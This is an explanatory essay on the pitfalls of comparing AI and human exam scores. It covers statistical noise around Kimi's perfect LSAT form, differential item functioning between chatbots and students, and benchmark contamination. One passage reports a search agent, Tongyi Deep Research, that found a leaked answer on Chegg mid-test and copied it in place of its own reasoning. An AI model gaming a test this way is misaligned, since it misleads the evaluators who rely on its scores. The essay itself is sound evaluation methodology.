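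If Kimi makes errors independently at that rate, its chance of a perfect form is 0.972⁷⁷, or about 11%. A perfect score would then be lucky, because the model would usually get one, two or three questions wrong. If errors instead cluster in difficult reading passages, perfect forms would be somewhat more common, because the same number of errors would fall on fewer forms.

The usual standard error is useless here, because √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is zero when *p* is 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula for large samples.) One alternative is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a perfect score would have only a 2.5% chance. For 77 questions that is 0.025^(1/77), or 95.3%, so the 95% interval is 95.3% to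 100%. This interval includes 97.2%, so the two results don't conflict.

Ku also gave Kimi the April 2025 form in other ways, and none of them produced another perfect score.

| Kimi K2 Thinking on the April 2025 form | Correct out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77 |
| Prompt to act as an expert and reason in set steps | 76 |
| Prompt to reply with only a letter | 74 |
| Answer options shuffled | 76 |
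| First of five new samples | 75 |

The headline result was also the best of many. Ku tested eight models with three prompts each, and three of the 24 scores on this form were perfect: Kimi's with the plain prompt and DeepSeek-R1's with the other two. If each model made errors independently, at the same rate as on the ten other forms, the chance that at least one of the eight would get a perfect score with the plain prompt alone was about 76%. The real chance was probably lower, because models tend to miss the same hard questions, but a perfect score from some model was still unsurprising.

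Kimi, the model with the perfect score, did worst of the study's five strongest models on the 1,037 questions. GPT-5 did best, with 98.8%, which gives it about a 41% chance of a perfect score on a form. But it missed one question on the April 2025 test.

Results from 77 questions can be misleading. On those questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, a small model in the study, scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, and the difference was statistically significant. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63% with the same prompts.

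Around half of the errors that Kimi and GPT-5 made in Ku's study depended on the run. Ku sampled five answers to each of the 1,037 questions. Kimi's first sample contained 29 errors, and taking the most common of its five answers corrected 14 of them and introduced two new ones. For GPT-5, the same method corrected 18 of 28. These counts don't support Ku's conclusion that the leading models' errors are deterministic, meaning that a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For these two models, the score depends on randomness between runs as well as on the choice of questions.

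The evidence for very high accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for perfection. The exact interval for Kimi's accuracy on the 1,037 questions is roughly 96% to 98%, and the five strongest models all scored above 97%. Changing the prompt changed each of their scores on this larger set by less than one point. These ten forms came out before the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen some of the questions. If that raised Kimi's 97.2%, its perfect score on the newer form was even less likely.

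The maximum LSAT score, 180, doesn't require answering every question correctly either. On the April 2025 form, 76 correct answers also convert to 180, so GPT-5 earned it too. If Kimi made errors at the same rate as on the other forms, it would make at most one on about 36% of forms of this length. Ku reports that the median score among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. People who score 180 have usually had some luck as well, so a comparison between them and Kimi should use several forms for both.

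## Do the questions work the same way for an AI as for people?

Suppose a physics test contains calculation items and diagram items. People get 70% of both kinds right, while an AI gets 95% of the calculation items right but only 45% of the diagram items. If the test has equal numbers of each, the AI scores 70% and appears to match people. If 80% of the items are calculations, it scores 85%, and if only 20% are, it scores 55%. People score 70% on all three versions, so the choice of items determines whether the AI scores above, level with or below them. Equating can't correct this, because the three versions are equally hard for people, and a conversion based on people's results wouldn't change the AI's scores.

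Real benchmarks have uneven mixes of questions too. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. In a simple average, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, though there is no obvious reason to think it is a better sign of general intelligence.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people and AIs of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. The comparison is between test-takers of equal ability because a group that is better at physics will do better on most physics items even if those items have no DIF.

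Measurement invariance is the corresponding property of a whole test. Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition, *F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ), where *X* stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, *g* for the group and *F* for the distribution of answers. This means that once you know a test taker's ability, learning that it is an AI doesn't change your prediction of its answers. The physics test fails this condition because, if you learn that a test taker who scored 70% is an AI, you should expect more correct calculations and more mistakes on diagrams.

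*Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for calling an item biased, because bias is only one possible explanation of the difference. For example, a diagram item may show DIF for an AI that is bad at reading diagrams and still be fair to it.

### Comparing test takers of equal ability

Exam boards use DIF methods to find items that are unfair to a group of candidates, such as a maths item with wording that confuses people still learning English. They call the baseline group the reference group and the group they are concerned about the focal group. Here, people are the reference group and AIs are the focal group.

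The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test takers into bands by their score, usually on the rest of the test, and compares the two groups within each band. Here are invented results for one item.

| Score on the rest of the test | People right | People wrong | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Higher band | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the lower band, people's odds are 1.5 and the AIs' are 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. In the higher band it is 4. The method combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

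α = Σ(*A*ₖ*D*ₖ/*N*ₖ) / Σ(*B*ₖ*C*ₖ/*N*ₖ).

For each band *k*, *A* and *B* are the numbers of people who got the item right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the same counts for AIs, and *N* is the total. Here the top of the fraction is 60 × 10/120 + 80 × 10/120 = 11.67, the bottom is 40 × 10/120 + 20 × 10/120 = 5, and α is 2.33. Among test takers with similar scores, people's odds of getting the item right are 2.33 times the AIs'. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and one below 1 would mean the item favours AIs.

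Judged by size alone, that is a large effect. Testers often convert the odds ratio α to −2.35 ln(α), which is −1.99 here. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives the usual cut-offs for the absolute value: below 1 is negligible, and 1.5 or more is large. But an item counts as large only if its absolute value is also significantly greater than 1. With just 40 AI answers, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.7, so this item would count as intermediate under the full rule. It would count as large if every cell had four times as many answers.

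Logistic regression uses the score itself instead of bands:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃*RG*.

*R* is the score on the rest of the test, and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for an AI. If β₃ is zero and β₂ isn't, the gap between people and AIs is the same at every score, which is called uniform DIF. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap changes with the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. In the example, with *R* set to 0 for the lower band and 1 for the higher one, β₂ is −0.41 and β₃ is −0.98. The AIs are behind in the lower band and further behind in the higher one, because high-scoring AIs do no better on this item than low-scoring ones. The common odds ratio of 2.33 averages over this change. (With so few answers, the change could also be chance.)

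Both methods assume that the matching score means the same thing for AI and people. *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that Mantel–Haenszel implicitly assumes that all the other items are free of DIF. This assumption is badly wrong for the physics test with equal numbers of calculation and diagram items. An AI that scores 70% overall is matched with people who score 70% overall, so the calculation items appear to favour the AI and the diagram items appear to favour people. If we match on calculation items alone, we compare the AI with people who also get 95% of them right. The calculation items then show no DIF, and the diagram items show much more than before. Both analyses are correct, because DIF is relative to the items used for matching. For the same reason, a DIF analysis can't reveal that a test as a whole is too easy or too hard for AI.

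### Chatbots on a chemistry test and an entrance exam

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied both methods to people and chatbots. They believe they were the first to use DIF on chatbots' test results. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024), two of the same researchers, Strugatski and Alexandron, had proposed using item response theory to catch students who let AI answer their multiple-choice tests.

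The new study used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took while preparing for their final exam, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took. Both tests included figures and formulas. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers gave each chatbot each test as a PDF 20 times, in separate sessions, and asked for a list of final answers. They then pooled the 120 answer sheets for each test.

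On the chemistry test, the published success rates average 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but these similar averages hide some very large gaps.

| Chemistry item | What it involved | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting a picture of particles | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 7 | Interpreting a picture of particles | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 12 | Knowing that salt consists of ions | 56.3% | 86.5% |
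| 14 | Getting from a gas volume to a mass | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| 15 | Using proportions of gas volumes | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution through several changes | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17 | Conservation of mass | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37.4% | 80.2% |

With Mantel–Haenszel, the researchers flagged an item if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. On the chemistry test, 17 of the 22 items met both criteria, as did 29 of the 40 on the entrance exam. With logistic regression, they required significance and an improvement of at least 0.035 in pseudo-R², a measure of how well the model fits. This flagged ten items on each test. The thresholds are conventions, and *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, a study of a health questionnaire, used 0.02 rather than 0.035 for the same kind of measure.

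Zeinfeld and colleagues ran placebo tests to see how often chance alone would produce a flag. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, so that any flag would be a false alarm, and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. They concluded that Mantel–Haenszel is too noisy and that logistic regression is reliable for items that correlate at 0.20 or more with the rest of the test.

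I'd put it less strongly, going by their counts.

Mantel–Haenszel produced 67 false alarms in 2,000 checks on the entrance exam (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test (2.5%), both below the 5% the significance level allows. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam but between 31 and 40 on the chemistry test, mostly from three items. Those three correlated at only 0.04 to 0.11 with the rest of the test, so matching people on the rest was little help in predicting who would get them right. Leaving such items out is sensible with either method.

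Logistic regression flagged 20 items across the two tests. Mantel–Haenszel also flagged all 20, but the published tables give every one of them the opposite direction. Item 17, for example, is a chatbot advantage in one table and a disadvantage in the other. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason to look for statistical artefacts. But if noise had set the directions, about half of them would have agreed, and the chance of 20 mismatches out of 20 would be about one in a million.

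The labels in the Mantel–Haenszel table appear to be reversed. In the raw scores, students did better on all eight chemistry items that the table lists as chatbot advantages, and chatbots did better on all nine that it lists as disadvantages. Matching on ability is unlikely to have reversed all of these differences. The chatbots' average was slightly higher than the students', so matching should make the chatbots' poor results on items 6 and 7 look even worse. The labels could have been reversed if, for example, the software treated the chatbots as the reference group. This is an inference from the published tables, and the researchers haven't confirmed it. If it is right, the two methods agree on which group did better on every item that both flagged. The paper's examples of items where chatbots have an advantage at equal ability despite lower raw scores would also be wrong.

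Neither method flagged item 20, even though every chatbot answer sheet had the correct answer and only 55% of students did. This may be because the odds of a correct answer aren't finite for a group with no wrong answers.

Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons why logistic regression had flagged certain items. They thought chatbots did well when a firm rule determines the answer. On item 12, the chatbots avoided the common misconception that table salt is made of atoms, and on item 17 they applied conservation of mass to the whole experiment, not just to the piece of metal. The experts thought chatbots did badly with pictures that leave things out, such as a diagram of a solution without its water molecules, and with wording that implies more than it states. In item 15, for example, the statement that the volumes "were measured under the same conditions" is the cue to use proportions.

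These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which side each item favoured before they started, and they didn't compare the flagged items with unflagged ones. Some of the reasons also conflict. The experts said the chatbots struggled with item 14 partly because it has many steps, but item 16 also has several steps and the chatbots got it right 92% of the time.

### Repeated runs are not separate test takers

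The 120 answer sheets came from six chatbots, and a chatbot tends to repeat its answers. The formula for clustered items, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, also applies to repeated runs of the same chatbot. With 20 runs per chatbot (*m*) and a correlation of 0.5 between them (ρ), the variance grows by a factor of 10.5, so the 120 sheets carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. If each chatbot always gave the same answers, the sheets would carry only as much information as six. Significance tests that treat the sheets as 120 independent test takers will find too many differences, at least if the claim is about chatbots in general.

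The placebo tests can't detect this problem, because they used 60 different people in place of the chatbots. The study does show that different items were hard for these six chatbots, taken together, than for these students. But pooling the chatbots' results can hide differences among them. An item that all the newer models get right and all the older ones get wrong would appear in the table at 50%.

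In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) ran ChatGPT 60 times on 26 questions about graphs of motion. They treated the results as a synthetic sample, but warned that the answers don't reflect any individual's understanding. ChatGPT's average score was similar to that of high-school-level students, but its correct answers were distributed differently across the questions. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered a questionnaire repeatedly as each of 200 invented people. Its answers for any one person varied only about a third as much as a statistical model fitted to real people predicted.

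Adding more AI models helps only to a limited extent, because models from the same company are related. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for DIF between companies on HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They had results from 81 models, but only OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11) had at least eight. When they matched models on one overall score, some items seemed to favour one company's models. When they matched on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, most of those items were no longer flagged. The overall score had combined several different tendencies, much as the physics total combines calculating and reading diagrams. Stewart and colleagues add that this doesn't rule out real differences between the companies.

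Another option is to fit an item response theory (IRT) model and compare item difficulties between groups, but this needs many test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated AI benchmark results under 18,000 conditions, with settings taken from six real benchmarks. Classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item characteristics and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A detailed IRT analysis of six chatbots would deserve little trust because the sample is small and their abilities fall into an older and a newer cluster.

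A claim about a single AI raises a different difficulty because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers haven't agreed on whether a model counts as an individual or a population. If it is an individual, it has only one level of ability, so nobody can estimate how its chance of answering an item correctly changes with ability. Researchers can still ask whether its pattern of answers would be unusual for a person with the same total score. Suppose the physics test has 50 items of each kind. A person with a 70% chance on every item would have a standard error of 6.5 points on each half, so the AI's scores of 95% and 45% are both almost four standard errors from that person's expected score of 70%.

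### When the wording causes the difference

A flagged item may be better evidence about the test than about the AI. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks from different moving viewpoints. Each model answered each question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode so they could hold its randomness setting constant.

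One question used the Italian phrase "solidale al corpo", which means fixed to the body. The English translation used "comoving", a word with a specialised meaning in relativity theory. GPT-5.2 got this question wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got it right. When the researchers changed "comoving" to "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models answered correctly every time with either word.

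Most of the gap on that question therefore came from one word. The students presumably took the Italian version, so nobody knows how often "comoving" would have misled English-speaking students. Because the test is so short, the change also shifted GPT-5.2's average by 3.7 points, enough to matter in a close comparison.

Other failures on the same test had different causes. One question asks how the speed of a drone flying straight across a river looks from a passing boat. About 84% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs because it misread the drone's path in the picture, and it still failed almost every time with reasoning switched on. On a question about liquid on a frictionless slope, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 7% to 60% at the medium setting and 90% at the high one. With reasoning on, its average over the whole test rose to about 85%.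 A DIF statistic would have flagged the failures caused by the wording, the picture and the reasoning setting in the same way.

Translation can change how difficult a question is for an AI, even when the translation has no obvious mistakes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 fairly small language models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each. A typical problem's rank varied between languages with a standard deviation of about 48 places, compared with about 72 if the rankings were unrelated. They traced the variation to particular items, not to whole languages. So if people took a test in one language and the AI took it in another, even a careful translation needs checking item by item. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*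 describes how health researchers already use DIF methods to check translated questionnaires.

### Should AI take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should measure AI with tests developed specifically for it instead of human tests. Psychologists build a test by starting with a theory of some trait, writing items that ought to reflect it, trying the items on a sample from a defined population, and keeping the ones whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. Sühr and colleagues argue that the score gets its meaning from this process, so it may not have that meaning for a test taker from outside the population. They compare such a score to the number a heart-rate monitor might display when strapped to a robot arm, which has no pulse.

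In their simplified model, the answer to item *i* is

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Uniform DIF corresponds to a different α for AIs, and non-uniform DIF to a different λ. Sühr and colleagues hold that unless researchers have tested for such differences, they can't read an AI's score as they would a person's.

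The evidence that questions work differently for an AI is strongest for personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three language models took a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits as people's do. Scoring can hide this, because contradictory answers can still produce an average that looks human. If a model gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", scoring reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the scale.

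Exams are less vulnerable to this objection because their answers are right or wrong. Someone who always picks option B on a four-option exam scores only about 25%. A high exam score is therefore good evidence that the AI can answer such questions by some method, whereas an average personality score shows very little about the AI.

The main reply to Sühr and colleagues is that a claim about success on specified tasks doesn't require AI and people to share a trait. A calculator and an accountant multiply in completely different ways, but we can still count how many problems each gets right. *Position* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, draws the underlying distinction between two theories of capability. In one, capability is average accuracy on a set of questions, and in the other, it is a latent ability that produces the answers. Under item response theory (IRT), two models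 with equal accuracy can have different abilities if they miss different items.

Sühr and colleagues accept part of this. They write that comparing AI with people on human tests can offer valuable insights, and they support benchmarks for ranking models. They still worry that a comparison between people and an AI on one task probably won't hold on another.

The reply works only for narrow claims. If the AI and the average person both get 70% on a physics test, it is true that their scores match, whatever happens inside either of them. But those scores don't support the claim that the AI understands physics as well as the average person, because the 70% depends on a mix of items that suits neither description of the AI. Even the narrow claim is interesting only if someone can explain why the test has that mix.

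### What to do with flagged items

DIF statistics don't show what caused a difference, so researchers have to read the flagged items. They should look for a bad translation, an image that the AI received at low quality, a setting that hurt its performance, or signs that it had seen the item in training. Intuition about difficulty isn't enough, because the question writers' labels on GPQA Diamond only weakly predicted which questions were hard for models. Researchers can repair a faulty item and run it again, as Tufino and colleagues did with "comoving", and report both results.

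An item with no fault should stay in the test. An AI that can't read diagrams will do badly on diagram items, and for a job that involves diagrams, that result is a valid finding. The chemistry averages show how much deleting items can change the results. They are based on the success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues published and the items they flagged with logistic regression.

| Chemistry items counted | Students | Chatbots |
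|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| Without the six flagged items that favour students | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| Without the four flagged items that favour chatbots | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Without all ten | 73.1% | 85.2% |

The chatbots are 20 points ahead or 3.5 points behind, depending on which items are left out. Deleting only the items on which chatbots excel brings the scores closest to a match. Even deleting all ten, which seems neutral, more than doubles the chatbots' lead.

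Some standard remedies for DIF in human testing don't work well for AI. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* mentions splitting an item so that each group has its own version, and checking whether DIF in different items cancels out over the whole test. Splitting would give the AI a separate difficulty for each diagram item, which would remove its weakness with diagrams from the comparison. On the physics test with equal numbers of each kind of item, DIF does cancel out, and this produces the misleading 70%.

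Reporting subscores for people and the AI in each content area is more informative. Researchers should choose the areas and their weights before they see the results, ideally from the exam's own specification or a study of the job. They can then test how much the total depends on the weights. On the physics test, if a share *w* of the items are calculations, the AI scores 45 + 50*w* per cent, which is within five points of people's 70% only if calculations make up 40% to 60% of the items.

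Readers can check this only if researchers publish results for each item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues they should. Zeinfeld and colleagues printed success rates for the chemistry items but not for the entrance exam, so readers can't make the same table for the exam from the paper alone.

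## Had the AI already seen the questions?

An AI sometimes gets a test question right because the question was in its training data. This contamination is hard to avoid because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and many exams and benchmarks are on the web.

### How models meet the questions

In the simplest case, the training data contains exact copies of the test questions. Benchmark creators usually publish their questions and answers as files, which programs that collect training text may pick up. Exam questions also circulate on revision sites and forums, often with worked solutions. A worked solution may help a model more than the answer alone, because it explains how to reach the answer.

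A model can also learn from a paraphrase or a translation of a test question. On *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem-solving in Russian and English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 580 questions correctly in Russian but not in English. The researchers tested it on the exact wording of those questions, and the results suggested that it had seen the Russian versions in training. Translation seems to have removed that advantage on those 580 questions, but Gemini may have remembered others well enough to answer them in either language.

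Some systems find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied AI agents that search the web before they answer medical questions. In one case, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer, dropped its own line of reasoning and copied it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so those pages can't have added much. (It may also have seen some of the questions in training, which would raise both scores.)

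Repeated tuning against a benchmark can raise a model's score even if the model never trains on the questions. Developers often make several versions of a model, test them all on the same benchmark and keep the best. Suppose 20 versions would each get 80% of new questions right. On a 100-question benchmark, the standard error of each score is 4 points, so if luck varied independently between versions, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. On a new set of questions, that version would score about 80%. Real versions answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the effect is usually smaller.

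### When is it ordinary study?

People also prepare with old exam papers, and their scores still count. They learn the content and style of the exam, which helps them on any version of it, and examiners then give them new questions. A candidate who saw the actual exam in advance would do better only on that version, so examiners would reject the result.

The same rule applies to an AI. Reading old versions of a test is ordinary study if the current test is new, even though a model can read far more of them than any person. Training on the test's own questions invalidates the comparison, unless the people had seen them too. Looking up a drug's side effects online is research, and it's fair if the people could do the same, but finding the test question online with its answer is like finding the answer key.

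Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, provide some evidence for this distinction. They analysed small language models that other researchers had trained on known material. Models trained on a benchmark's test questions did 18.7 percentage points better on the original wording than on paraphrases, after an adjustment for the paraphrases' difficulty. For models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions, the difference was close to zero (−1.2 points). Practice may well have improved those models' scores, but it gave them no special advantage on the original wording. This evidence is thin because only two models had trained on the practice questions alone.

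When examiners reuse ideas, it is harder to tell study from contamination. For *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new maths contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched for earlier versions of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a US contest for high-school students. They found similar versions of eight online. Human contestants could have seen those problems too, though a model is more likely to have read all eight. Most of them were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues think they made no difference to the overall results.

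### Correcting the score

If researchers know how many items the model has seen, they can estimate its score on the rest. Let *s* be the share of items seen, *m* the model's accuracy on those items, and *p* its accuracy on unseen items. Then

observed = *s*·*m* + (1 − *s*)·*p*, so *p* = (observed − *s*·*m*)/(1 − *s*).

Suppose an AI scores 80% on a test, has seen 20% of the items, and got 95% of those right (*m*). Its score on the unseen items, *p*, is then (0.80 − 0.19)/0.80, or about 76%. If the human mean is 78%, the AI goes from two points above it to about two points below. With *m* still at 95%, the AI's lead disappears once it has seen 12% of the items.

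Researchers rarely know *s* or *m*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects estimates of the share of contaminated items, which range from about 16% of MMLU for Meta's Llama 2 to over 90% of some benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-3. Two checks can disagree about the same questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found closely matching text with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They then asked six models to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong option. On average, a model did this well enough to count as contaminated on 72.5% of the questions.

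If the observed score is 80% and *m* is 95%, *p* is 78% using the first figure and 40% using the second. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The first figure may be too low, since a web search isn't a search of the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate how much contamination raised the scores, but they do this by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4, so their estimate isn't a measurement.

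A range is therefore more honest than a single corrected score. Here is *p* for an observed score of 80% under nine assumptions.

| Share of items seen | 85% of seen items right | 95% right | 100% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The AI stays above the human mean of 78% in only three of the nine cases. The formula also uses *p* as the model's accuracy on new items in general, which is right only if the seen and unseen items are equally hard. If the most widely copied items are easy, the unseen items are harder than average and *p* is too low. Comparing the AI with people on the unseen items alone reduces this problem.

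Search agents leave a record of the pages they visit, which makes *s* and *m* easier to estimate. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to about 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. Its overall score was 87.3%, so *p* was about 85%. Without web search it scored 72.5%, so most of the gain from searching presumably came from legitimate research.

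Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But their detector found leaked answers for only three of those questions, which could account for two percentage points at most. The rest of the difference in scores may have come from comparing questions that weren't equally hard.

### Looking for traces

The most direct check is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. Developers can do this, but outsiders usually can't, because most companies keep their training data secret. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and a match doesn't prove that the model memorized the matching text.

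Dates are easier to check. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training data ended, which is why the newest LSAT form was useful. Dates help much less with older tests. Researchers can compare models from before and after a benchmark's release, but the later models are also more capable. Xiao and Cheng tried this comparison with 69 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Exposure to the problems seemed to raise scores with one way of averaging over the questions and lower them with another.

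A third check is to give the model part of a question and see whether it can recite the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a popular set of 500 maths problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

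That is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500. Weaker results are harder to interpret, because the end of a question is often predictable. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5-Math came out, yet the model completed five of the 30 problems exactly when given the first 80% of each. The check can also miss a model that has memorized an answer but can't reproduce the question, and it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the score.

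### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can estimate the effect on the score by rewording the items and testing the model again. If the model relied on remembered text, it should do worse. *MathConstruct* (2025) reports such a test on 12 models, and their scores barely changed. The one apparent gap, 4.0 ± 3.6 points for OpenAI's o1-mini, was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

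The method fails if the model trained on a paraphrase. In Xiao and Cheng's study, models that had trained on the paraphrases scored 9.1 points lower on the originals, again after the adjustment for difficulty. Their training could be detected only with a third set of newly written questions, on which they scored 33.4 points lower than on the paraphrases.

Across 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng found almost the same ranking with original and reworded questions (a correlation of 0.997). They conclude that contamination mostly raises these models' scores by similar amounts. As on ImageNet, a shift shared by all the models preserves their ranking but can still distort a comparison with people. As Xiao and Cheng acknowledge, their method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally, so it can't show how much AI scores are inflated relative to human ones.

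Rewording can also change how hard a question is. In HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending for a short text, the creators designed the wrong endings to be tempting. Even models with no known exposure to the benchmark scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. In Reddy M and Karmakar's study, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals, while four of the other five models scored lower. GPT-4o may have scored higher because its own wording is easier for it.

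People therefore need to take the rewritten items too. Suppose an AI's score drops from 80% to 74% on the new wording. Compared with people's old score of 78%, the AI looks four points behind. But if people's score also drops, from 78% to 73%, the AI is still a point ahead, and most of its drop came from harder wording.

Testing the new wording only on other AI models isn't enough, because a rewritten question that is as hard as the original for models may be easier or harder for people. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that models' error rates on two sets of maths problems correlated only moderately with human difficulty ratings, at 0.35 and 0.54.

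### A new arithmetic test

Writing new questions to the same specification avoids any link to the old wording. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 new problems without any help from AI. A second group solved them independently, and the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed. After further checks, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k.

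They also checked that the two sets were alike for people. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In another check, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on the old set and 4.36 on the new one. This check found no sign that the new problems were harder, though it measured speed more than accuracy, and with so few people the difference could be luck.

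The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on the old questions. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both. So did Mistral Large, although the rest of the Mistral family did worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers kept the old questions out of the training data for that model alone. They think it was good enough at arithmetic that remembered answers didn't matter. In that case, *m* and *p* in the mixture formula are nearly equal, so the score is about right whatever share of the items the model had seen.

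Exposure to the text explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was just 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect indirect causes, such as training on very similar material or choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, yet the Llemma models did about as well on the new set.

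### New contests

Maths contests for people supply new questions and human scores every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. To adjust for differences in difficulty, they matched scores at the same human percentile, as in equipercentile equating. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 contest than their 2025 scores predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. On HMMT, a less prominent contest, the differences were much smaller.

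Balunovic and colleagues blame contamination. The 2024 problems may also have suited AI better than people, which a conversion based on human scores can't correct. That could explain a shift shared by all the models, but it is harder to see why it would help QwQ so much more than the rest.

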